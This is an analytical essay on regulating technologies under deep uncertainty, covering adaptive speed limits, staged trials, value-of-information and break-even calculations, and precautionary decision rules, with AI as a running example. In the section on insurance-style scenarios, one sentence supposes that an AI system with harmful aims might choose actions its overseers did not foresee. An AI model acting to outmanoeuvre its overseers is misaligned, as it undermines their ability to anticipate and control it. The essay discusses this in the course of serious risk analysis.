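In the models so far, a government chooses the pace. Firms have a reason to go faster, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the damage. If the damage could be four times a sector's output, firms in that sector act as if it could be only twice the output. With both growth rates, firms would complete the switch more than ten years too early. They might also switch in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy, so it might adopt the technology first when it should adopt last. A uniform tax would slow all firms but could not change this order.

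Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how to regulate a firm that learns about a technology both by waiting and by using it. The firm chooses the technology's scale at each date and can never reduce it. The technology is either good or bad, and the firm may know more than the regulator. Compared with society, the firm cares relatively more about the gains from a good technology and less about the losses from a bad one.

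They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose at that date if it controlled the technology itself, given what it has learned from time and from use. The firm can operate at any scale up to the cap without paying a tax. For example, a regulator might let an AI company serve up to 100,000 customers in the first year. If the evidence is good, it could raise the cap to a million in the second year, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

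This rule has the best worst-case guarantee. A rule's guarantee is the lowest expected payoff it could give society, across every way the firm might learn and every set of preferences of the assumed kind. The guarantee does not rule out the technology's worst outcome, because an expected payoff averages over the good and bad cases using their probabilities.

The proof starts with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. No rule can do better with this firm than the regulator would by controlling the technology directly, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. The speed limit guarantees this result. A better-informed firm will stay below the limit only if it expects to gain from holding back. Because the firm is more eager to expand than society is, holding back is then good for society too. The regulator can therefore benefit from the firm's private information without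 having to obtain it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator can never, at any later date, replace the rest of it with something that would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects the regulator to abandon the rule can change its behaviour to influence the next one.

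Any other rule with the same guarantee must set the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty, so it can differ only in its taxes or subsidies below the cap. If these make a larger scale cheaper for the firm, they push a cautious firm to expand. A regulator that reconsidered the rule would want to remove that incentive, since the firm might have good private reasons for caution. Removing all such incentives leaves only the speed limit.

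The guarantee allows for the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but not about the technology. To calculate the cap, the regulator needs a probability that the technology is good, society's payoff at every scale if it is good and if it is bad, and a description of how evidence will arrive. The model supplies all of these. When the estimate cannot be completed, at least one is missing, so the theorem supports a cap that changes with the evidence but does not determine its level. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

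### Small trials and staged deployment

A speed limit is a form of staged deployment: widening the use of a technology in steps and deciding at each step whether to go on. Regulators can also choose the steps by sector. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting sectors with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely while the others wait until a set date. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial choose between public release and withdrawal. They find that this works better than a tax equal to the expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

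*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) likewise favours small experiments over a pause, because they can reveal harm while the damage can still be limited. The rarer the harm, the larger the experiment needed to detect it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology seriously injures one user in 10,000 and an 80% chance that it injures no one. Even if the technology is harmful, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no injury, so a clean result lowers the probability of harm only from 20% to about 18%. With 30,000 users, a clean result lowers it to about 1%. These figures assume that investigators would recognise an injury and its cause.

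A larger trial does not help if it is still too small to cause the harm. Suppose AI tutors cause no trouble until most schools use them, and that publishers then stop producing textbooks and new teachers no longer learn to plan lessons. Trials in 5%, 10% and then 30% of schools would not reveal this. Each success might make officials more confident, but none would be evidence about what happens at 80%.

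Some harms appear only when many people use a technology for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this, noting that a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed. A harm may not appear when a million people use a system for a month or when a hundred people use it for ten years, but appear when a million people use it for ten years. Running both smaller trials therefore doesn't replace the larger one. A trial can also miss harms because volunteers and trained professionals may use the system more carefully than the public will, and people who want to misuse it may not join.

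A trial can also be the irreversible step. If researchers release a few hundred insects with a genetic change designed to spread through the wild population, the change can reach far more insects than they released. If a developer publishes the parameters of an AI model, anyone who downloads them can keep a copy, so withdrawing the model later has little effect. In such cases, the evidence has to come from sealed laboratories, simulations or a version that cannot spread. Even a trial that is technically easy to end can create users and suppliers who object to ending it, and their number grows with each stage.

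Planners can prepare for some of these problems by deciding in advance what they will do with the results. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method called "dynamic adaptive policy pathways", using water management in the Rhine delta as their case. Planners list the available actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then choose which indicators to monitor and what values should trigger a switch to another action. London's plan for flood protection on the Thames follows the same principle. The authorities can bring forward the decision on replacing the Thames Barrier if the sea rises faster than expected, or postpone it if the rise is slower.

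This approach doesn't require a probability for every future, but the trigger has to leave enough time to act. If the harm from a technology doubles every six months and withdrawing it takes a year, the harm will quadruple during the withdrawal, so the trigger can be at most a quarter of the largest harm society would accept. Sea level suits this method because it rises slowly and gauges can measure it. A threshold harm like the one in the schools example may not be measurable until it is too late to respond.

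## When does unfinished analysis justify delay?

Officials who pause a technology usually argue that they need more evidence. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate what more evidence is worth. Before paying for a study, the decision-maker lists its possible results, decides what she would do after each, and averages the payoffs. The value of the information is this average minus the payoff she would expect without the study.

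Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, used the method in 1966 to show that a large uncertainty may be hardly worth resolving. In his example, put into dollars, a firm is bidding for a contract. The work could cost the firm anything from nothing to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from nothing to $2 million, with all values equally likely. The firm's best bid is $1.25 million, which brings an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only about $10,000 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it.

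A study justifies delay only if its result could arrive in time to change the choice and would improve the expected outcome by more than the delay worsens it. In the earlier two-period example, the chance of harm was 40%, committing now was worth 22, and pausing without learning anything was worth 12. Now suppose a laboratory can use the pause to run a test that flags 70% of harmful technologies but also 20% of safe ones. The chance of harm would be 70% after a flag, so the government would drop the technology, and 20% after a clean result, so the government would release it. Pausing for this test is worth about 34, compared with 22 for committing now.

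A weaker test flags 60% of harmful technologies and 50% of safe ones. A flag from this test raises the chance of harm to only 44%. A government that has already paused should release the technology if that chance is below about 45%, so it would release the technology whatever the result. The test provides some evidence, but pausing for it gains nothing and loses the 10 from the first period.

The value of pausing also depends on the chance, q, that a complete answer arrives during the pause. Pausing is worth 12 + 48q, which exceeds 22 only if q is above about 0.21. The same threshold applies to the chance that officials will act on bad news. When both are uncertain, the two chances multiply, and their product must exceed the threshold. If the answer has a 50% chance of arriving and officials have a 40% chance of acting on bad news, the product is 0.2, so the government should commit.

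An answer can also go out of date. In a 2024 RAND exercise, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to the quality of their plans. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, asked whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon. Developers have also released far more capable models than those the exercise tested. For a technology that changes this quickly, q should count only answers that will still apply when officials use them.

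If the estimate can never be completed, q is zero, and the missing figure gives the government no reason to wait. It may still have other reasons to refuse. The expected value may be negative on the best available judgement, as it is here once the chance of harm exceeds one half. The government may want time to prepare, for example by training doctors to treat the harm, which makes a later release safer even if nobody learns anything new. It may believe that the people who would bear the harm should agree to it first, or that unreliable probabilities call for extra weight on the worst outcomes. Supporters of a pause therefore have to defend one of these reasons.

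Even very valuable information does not always justify delay. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, cites an estimate that early information about climate thresholds could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product. Information worth that much would justify an enormous research budget. But governments can cut emissions while the research continues, so its value justifies postponing the cuts only if the information would be much less useful once they had begun.

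### Break-even analysis

Officials can sometimes decide without the missing figure by using break-even analysis. They work out how large the figure would have to be to change the decision, then ask whether it could plausibly be that large. The environmental law blog Legal Planet, in *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), gives the example of a project with benefits of $60 million and quantifiable costs of $55 million. Its unquantifiable costs would have to exceed $5 million to make the project a bad one.

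In the two-period example, let p be the probability of harm. Committing now is worth 10 + 100(1 − p) − 120p, or 110 − 220p, and never committing is worth 0, so committing is better when p is below 0.5. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.2 to 0.4, committing is worth between 22 and 66, which is better than never committing wherever p falls in that range. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, committing is worth between −44 and 44, so either choice could be better. The most useful study would then be one that could show whether p is above or below 0.5, even if its exact value remained uncertain.

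The same method applies to choosing between committing now and pausing for an answer. An answer saves 120 if it arrives and the technology is harmful, so its expected benefit is 120pq. The pause costs 10. As long as p is below about 0.45, pausing is better if pq is greater than 1/12.

| Probability of harm (p) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of an answer (q) that justifies a pause | 83% | 42% | 28% | 21% |

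A range from 0.2 to 0.4 for p therefore rules out refusing the technology permanently, but it may leave open whether to pause first. If the chance of an answer is above 42%, the government should pause, and if it is below 21%, the government should commit. Between 21% and 42%, the decision depends on where p lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Circular A-4 and the dispute over break-even analysis

US agencies use break-even analysis under Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's instructions for analysing proposed regulations. Under the 2003 version, an agency that cannot quantify an important benefit should work out how small that benefit could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. When a rule restricts a technology, the benefit is the harm the rule prevents. In 2012, for example, the Justice Department could not reliably predict how much sexual abuse its new prison standards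 would prevent. It estimated that the standards would cost about $470 million a year and calculated that preventing about 1% of the abuse would justify the cost.

Under the circular, an agency that lacks data may consider deferring its decision, but it should weigh the benefit of further study against the cost of waiting. It should consider the value of more information especially carefully when an investment is irreversible. If the agency cannot give probabilities, the circular recommends presenting several scenarios and discussing which is most likely. Farber criticises this advice as vague because it does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

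OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 version of the circular in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). The administration rescinded the 2023 version that month, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article in the Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis. The 2003 text is therefore the current guidance again. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (April 2025) keeps the general duty to assess costs and benefits, including those of not regulating. Agencies should use the best information reasonably available, so they do not have to wait for a complete estimate.

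A regulation that passes a break-even test may now also need offsetting repeals. Under the January order, an agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. The order also required the total added cost of the regulations completed in fiscal year 2025 to be well below zero. These limits count only costs, so they may apply even to a regulation that would clearly prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

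The best-known defender of break-even analysis is Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he recommended it for cases in which agencies cannot quantify a benefit or cost. He argued in *Nonquantifiable* (2013) that it is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the missing figure. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner objected in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) that break-even analysis is no substitute for an estimate. They argued that an agency with some idea of the benefit should estimate it and do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while an agency with no idea has nothing to compare with the break-even figure.

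Masur and Posner are right that knowing the break-even probability, here 0.5, doesn't help someone who has no view of the actual probability. But a range can settle the choice even when no number inside it has better support than the others, as the range from 0.2 to 0.4 does here. A single best guess can also hide that the evidence does not settle the choice. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, committing is worth 11 at a guess of 0.45 and −11 at a guess of 0.55, so an agency that published only its guess would seem to have an answer when it did not. Publishing a number lets critics challenge it and improve on it, but so does publishing a range and the reasons for it.

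Some missing figures depend on value judgments rather than facts about the technology. Sunstein includes human dignity and fairness among the things that agencies may consider without quantifying. If officials already know what a surveillance system can do and disagree only about how much privacy matters, another technical study will not settle the question, so they can decide now as well as later.

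### Asking experts and insurers for the missing figure

If the range is too wide to settle the choice, officials can ask experts for probabilities. In Roger Cooke's method, the organisers also test each expert on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used this method in 2019 to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. The experts' combined median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Planners can use such a range, though nobody can check it until the end of the century.

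Experts may also disagree so much that combining their answers hides the disagreement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. This gap matters if a decision would change at a probability of 1%, which lies between the two estimates, but not if it would change only at 50%.

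In both exercises, the organisers knew which harm to ask about. Carpenter and colleagues are concerned with AI catastrophes that nobody has described yet. They propose extending a practice used in terrorism insurance, where the US Treasury gives insurers a detailed account of an imaginary attack. In one account, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, in a light wind from the southwest. The insurers then estimate their likely losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

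For AI, one team would write such scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and damage of each. An agency would add the results to its estimate of the total risk, publish them with the scenario, and commission the next one. A scenario with a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst outside the programme who had only a 30% chance of including that scenario would underestimate the loss by $70 million a year on average.

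The two groups are separate so that the underwriters can treat a frightening scenario sceptically. Carpenter and colleagues worry about overestimates as well as omissions, because one exaggerated scenario could push the estimated risk past the level at which a regulator bans or delays a system. A single scenario is more likely to do this early in the programme, when there are few others to average it with.

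Their proposal is better at estimating the size of a loss than its probability. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, which they can do from the strength of the bomb and the value of the buildings around it. The AI version also requires the probability that the scenario will happen, and there is no record to check that number against. In their model, underwriters' errors about losses add noise but average out to zero, which would not happen if all the underwriters made the same mistake.

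Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The writers may keep returning to familiar dangers, one disaster may set off another, and harms that nobody imagines are left out of the estimate. An AI system with harmful aims might choose actions that its overseers did not think of. Their paper contains a proposal and a mathematical model, but no trial.

The scenarios may be useful even if their probability estimates are poor. In one, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Working through the steps suggests places to intervene, such as monitoring for dangerous requests and checking laboratory supplies. A government might adopt some of these precautions whether it commits to the technology or pauses it.

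### Deciding how long to analyse

The threshold for q raises another difficulty because q is itself an estimate. Officials could study how likely the main study is to succeed, but they would then have to ask whether that preliminary study is worth doing. The economist John Conlisk discussed this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). If thinking takes time and effort, the best way to solve a problem has to take that into account, but working out how much thinking is best is a new problem that also takes time and effort.

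Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that a theory of choice can be possible despite the regress of deciding how to decide. He built a model in which the person's options include ways of deciding, ways of deciding how to decide, and so on, until further levels add nothing new. This gives economists a consistent description of someone for whom thinking takes time and effort, but it doesn't give a ministry a way to work out how many months to spend on a report.

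The higher levels often matter less in practice. Suppose officials think that q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Pausing is then worth 12 + 48 × 0.3 = 26.4 on average, so they should pause. If they could learn q first, they would commit when it was 0.1, for 22, and pause when it was 0.5, for 36. The average is 29, so learning q is worth 29 − 26.4 = 2.6, compared with 48 for learning whether the technology is harmful. Since a full period of delay lowers the value by 10, a review of the study's prospects should not delay the release by more than about a quarter of a period.

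A common stopping rule is to continue as long as the next study is worth more than it costs. In the version Carpenter and colleagues derive for their programme, the agency commissions another scenario if the gains in accuracy, protection and flexibility at least cover the cost of writing and assessing it. They prove that a best stopping point exists. But to find it, the agency has to predict the value of a scenario that nobody has imagined yet, and as long as such scenarios remain, the best programme might never end.

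Officials who consider only the next study can also stop studying too early. The weaker laboratory test was worth nothing alone because a flag raised the chance of harm only to 44%, not enough to change the government's decision. But if two such independent tests both flagged the technology, the chance of harm would rise to 49% and the government would drop it. The pair is worth about 2.3, but officials who judged each test separately would never order the first.

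In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed a simpler approach, which he called "satisficing". He argued that people rarely look for the best option. They decide what would be good enough, take the first option that meets that standard, and lower the standard if the search goes badly. Officials could apply this by stopping their analysis as soon as the whole range for p lies on one side of 0.5. If the estimate cannot be completed, the range may never narrow enough for this, so they also need a deadline.

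Officials can set that deadline by calculating what is lost by waiting. If each period of delay loses another 10 and the later payoffs stay the same, a certain answer at the end of the pause is worth 120p, so a pause of more than 12p periods is worse than committing at once. If p is at most 0.4, the longest worthwhile pause is 4.8 periods, however good the study is. Officials can calculate this limit without knowing q, but they need to know how large the harm could be. If they don't, they can only set the deadline by judgement.

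A deadline also needs a default for what happens if the question is still open on that date. The default should be to release the technology if the range for p at the deadline is 0.2 to 0.4, and to refuse it if the range is 0.6 to 0.8. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, expected values do not determine the default, so officials need another rule.

The default outcome at the deadline also affects who will try to finish the analysis. A developer with worrying results can gain by delaying the study if the technology will be released when the analysis is unfinished, while opponents can gain by obstructing the study if the technology will be refused. Officials can reduce this problem by giving the work to someone who has no stake in the result.

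### Rules with no end date

In many disputes, one side wants to "pause until the analysis is complete" and the other wants to "proceed until harm is shown". If nobody can complete the analysis, the first rule becomes a permanent ban and the second becomes permanent permission. In the two-period example, a permanent ban is worth 0, while permanent permission is worth 22 if the probability of harm is 0.4 and −22 if it is 0.6. Which rule is better therefore depends on the probability of harm, but neither rule depends on it.

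No one can satisfy the first rule if "complete" means ruling out all harm. If 3 million people use a product and none is injured, the injury rate could still be as high as 1 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. No trial can lower this limit to zero, so the rule has to state what rate would be low enough.

The second rule, "proceed until harm is shown", can last for decades even when someone could have found the harm. In 1925, the makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in the United States after several workers died producing the additive. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended that the government continue the research as use spread. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research on the subject. The United States did not completely ban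 lead in petrol for road vehicles until 1996. With an irreversible technology, evidence of harm may also come too late to help. The rule then works as a temporary one only for whatever use people can still stop.

A later government can lift an open-ended pause but cannot take back an irreversible release. This is an advantage of pausing, but in the two-period example it is too small to justify waiting without new information.

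## Which choice rules work without probabilities?

If the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of committing may be positive or negative, and officials need another way to choose. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that use no probabilities and a few that use a range of them. The rules often lead to different choices, and each requires a judgement about something else in place of the missing probability.

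One set of payoffs is enough to compare the rules. In the two-period example, committing now brings 110 if the technology is safe (10 + 100) and −110 if it is harmful (10 − 120). Never committing brings 0 either way. Suppose the government can also deploy the technology in stages, which brings 60 if the technology is safe, because use grows slowly, and −20 if it is harmful, because officials withdraw it after the first stage.

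Pausing is not a separate option here because waiting will not reveal the costs. A temporary pause would only lose the first-period gain of 10, and a permanent pause is the same as never committing.

| | Safe | Harmful | Worst case | Largest regret | Average with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 110 | −110 | −110 | 110 | 0 |
| Never commit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Staged deployment | 60 | −20 | −20 | 50 | 20 |

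### Four rules applied to the same payoffs

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule in the 1940s. It selects the option whose worst case is least bad, which in this table means never committing. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, so officials can use it even if they cannot put numbers on the harms. But only the worst case affects the choice. If staged deployment could either gain a million or lose 1, maximin would still select never committing.

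Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If the technology is safe, staged deployment brings 50 less than committing. If it is harmful, staged deployment brings 20 less than never committing. The largest regret for staged deployment is therefore 50, compared with 110 for each of the other options, so the rule selects staged deployment. Unlike maximin, minimax regret treats a forgone benefit as a loss.

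Maximin and minimax regret can give different answers about which option is more cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for reasons that scientists do not fully understand. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover without it or die regardless. The iron would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 if iron is added and −12 if nothing is done, so maximin selects doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret selects adding iron. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome.

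Minimax regret also has a defect that the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose the government could also invest in a rival technology that succeeds only if this one proves harmful. The investment would lose 200 if this technology is safe and gain 150 if it is harmful.

| | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
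|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| Never commit | 110 | 150 | 150 |
| Staged deployment | 50 | 170 | 170 |
| Rival technology | 310 | 0 | 310 |

The rival technology has the largest regret, so the rule does not select it. But including it changes the choice from staged deployment to never committing. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

A much older rule treats every possibility as equally likely. Staged deployment then averages 20 and the other options average 0. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this method essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If she splits "safe" into two cases with the same payoffs, the probability of safety rises to two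 thirds, and committing becomes the best option, averaging about 37 compared with 33 for staged deployment. If she instead lists four kinds of harm rather than one, the probability of harm rises to four fifths, and never committing becomes the best option.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that the decision-maker give each option's best case a weight a, between 0 and 1, and its worst case a weight of 1 − a. Committing is then worth 220a − 110, staged deployment 80a − 20, and never committing 0. Never committing is best if a is below 0.25, staged deployment if a is between 0.25 and about 0.64, and committing if a is higher. The decision-maker sets a according to how optimistic they want to be, and cannot find the right value by studying the technology.

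In this table, the value of a has the same effect as a probability that the technology is safe. Never committing has the highest expected value if the chance of harm is above 75%, staged deployment if it is between about 36% and 75%, and committing if it is below that range. An observer can therefore say that the government acted as if it believed in some such probability, whatever it chooses. Economists such as Milton Friedman concluded that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was not valid. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strange noises, and that this would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. The inference is still a useful check, because officials who prefer staged deployment should be able to defend a chance of harm between about 36% and 75% or give another reason for their choice.

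### When is the worst case a good guide?

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defended it for situations where people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built what he called a core precautionary principle on these three conditions, adding that the threat must be realistic.

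Gardiner illustrated the idea with two gambles whose probabilities nobody knows. One ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The extra $50 matters so little compared with being shot that it makes sense to take the safer gamble. He argued that climate change also meets the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable for the world economy.

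In the payoff table, Gardiner's conditions may rule out less than maximin does. If society could not accept a loss of 110 but could accept a loss of 20, the conditions would give no reason to reject staged deployment. The kind of gain forgone also matters, because people may care little about a gain of 110 if it means slightly cheaper clothes, but a great deal if it means a treatment for malaria.

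Sunstein worries that the conditions make the principle trivial. A society that can remove a possible catastrophe at almost no cost should obviously do so, but real disputes are usually about expensive precautions. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds that many rules agree with maximin in these easy cases, so the cases do not show which rule to follow when precaution is costly. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precaution has no single core and consists of diverse practices that nobody can rank by strength.

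Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of bringing great wealth and otherwise ends terribly, while a second is certain to end badly, but not as badly as the worst outcome of the first. Maximin requires choosing the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that this example supplies the probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for cases without them. He accepts the objection if people know that the probability of disaster is very low, even if they know only a range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

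He would decide whether to follow maximin by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. If a technology could either bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, maximin implies a ban, but a society that can easily bear that loss might reasonably allow the technology. This comparison doesn't need probabilities, but it needs at least rough numbers for the outcomes. It also has to include the other uses of the money, because a society that pays to prevent every conceivable catastrophe may have nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely.

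A limit on acceptable losses is a milder way to guard against the worst case. Sunstein cites research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most people, when asked how to distribute goods, wanted the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum. He thinks a similar compromise suits precautions. If the largest acceptable loss is 50, the government rules out committing and can choose staged deployment for its higher average. If the limit is 10, the only option left is never to commit. People have to use judgement to set the limit, but they can debate it without knowing any probabilities.

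Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Under the first, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. Under the second, regulators facing a possible catastrophe should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected harm from catastrophes. The first principle resembles the value of waiting in the two-period example, so it gives little help if no useful information will arrive, while the second does not depend on learning.

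### When refusing the technology is also dangerous

Gardiner's conditions fail if refusing the technology could also lead to disaster. Suppose there might be a pandemic that would cause a loss of 150. Full use of the technology would prevent it, even if the technology proved harmful in other ways, and staged deployment would prevent half of the loss. The worst case is then −150 for never committing, −110 for committing and −95 for staged deployment. Maximin now selects staged deployment, or committing if staged deployment is unavailable, no matter how unlikely the pandemic is.

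Never committing can still have the least bad worst case even when it risks a grave loss. If a harmful version of the technology would do nothing against the pandemic, committing could end in both disasters, at −260, and staged deployment could end at −170. Both are worse than the worst outcome of never committing.

Catriona McKinnon defends precautions against climate change by comparing the worst case of taking them with the worst case of not taking them. If society takes precautions, the worst case is that it did not need them and wasted money. If it does not, the worst case is a release of methane that makes survival on Earth very difficult or impossible. Her argument is harder to apply to a technology that might save lives, because the worst case of refusing it is much more serious than wasted money. Sunstein makes this point about artificial intelligence, where removing every worst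 case would also mean losing large gains in health and safety.

Critics have turned this problem into a general objection to the precautionary principle. Treaties and laws contain many versions of the principle, the strongest of which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms are incoherent because regulation creates risks too. A government that must avoid every possible harm may neither release a new medicine nor withhold it. Neil Manson made a similar argument about catastrophes in 2002. Any precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe in the long run, so a principle that applies to mere possibilities forbids the precaution as well.

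Some defenders would therefore require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. This excludes far-fetched stories, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution meet the same standard. Others would consider only the danger most relevant in the context. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then not have to consider whether the drugs encourage resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm.

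Steel's own reply relies on proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. For example, Steel argues that climate change could be catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A version that restricts potentially catastrophic activities can therefore support the tax without also forbidding it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

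In the pandemic example, a version that rules out any possible loss above 100 forbids both committing and never committing but allows staged deployment. If staged deployment were unavailable, it would forbid both remaining options and so fail the consistency test. With the limit raised to 120, it would forbid only never committing. Steel's reply prevents the contradiction, but the answer can then depend on where someone sets the limit.

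A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he does not define "catastrophe" or explain how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The review also objects that he lets caution influence how scientists judge the evidence, which rules governments use, and what those rules require. The same harm could therefore count two or three times.

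A further difficulty is deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to require precautions. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes this problem for AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. One proposal is to take precautions whenever the probability of sentience exceeds a threshold. But researchers disagree about what would indicate consciousness and whether those indicators apply to machines, so any estimate has a large margin of error. If the threshold lies within that margin, nobody can say confidently whether the precautions should apply. Avoiding every system whose consciousness is uncertain does not solve the problem, because experts also disagree about which systems those are.

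This argument does not rule out every threshold. If the estimates for a system ran from 5% to 40%, they would all be above a threshold of 1% and below one of 60%. But the argument does create a problem for Gardiner's condition that a threat must be realistic. As Sunstein notes, someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a judgement about its probability.

McClelland proposes that developers ask whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, a question he thinks research is more likely to answer. They would then avoid building systems that have such states. A system without them cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. He acknowledges that this policy would mean giving up a lot if advanced AI turned out to need such states. A similar substitution could work for other technologies. For instance, if biologists can show that a modified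 organism is sterile, they can rule out its spread through breeding without predicting what it would do in the wild.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Maximin takes no account of likelihood, although officials often know something about it. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a rule that uses such partial knowledge, called maxmin expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and here the payoffs serve as utilities. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

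If p is the chance of harm, the expected value is 110 − 220p for committing, 60 − 80p for staged deployment, and 0 for never committing. The table shows each option's lowest expected value for several ranges of p.

| Range for p | Commit now | Staged deployment | Never commit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 44 | 36 | 0 | Commit |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −44 | 4 | 0 | Staged |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | −66 | −4 | 0 | Never |
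| 0 to 1 | −110 | −20 | 0 | Never |

The rule gives the same result as maximin when the range runs from 0 to 1, and the same result as maximising expected value when the range is a single probability. In this example, only the top of the range matters, because committing and staged deployment both get worse as the chance of harm rises. Raising the top from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the choice from staged deployment to never committing, and experts may be unable to say which limit is right. Other theorists prefer not to rank two options when the range allows either to be better.

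Maxmin expected utility explains the choices that Ellsberg observed with his urns. Suppose a player thinks that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls in the undisclosed urn are red. Whether he bets on red or black, his lowest chance of winning with that urn is 40%, so he prefers the urn with 50 balls of each colour.

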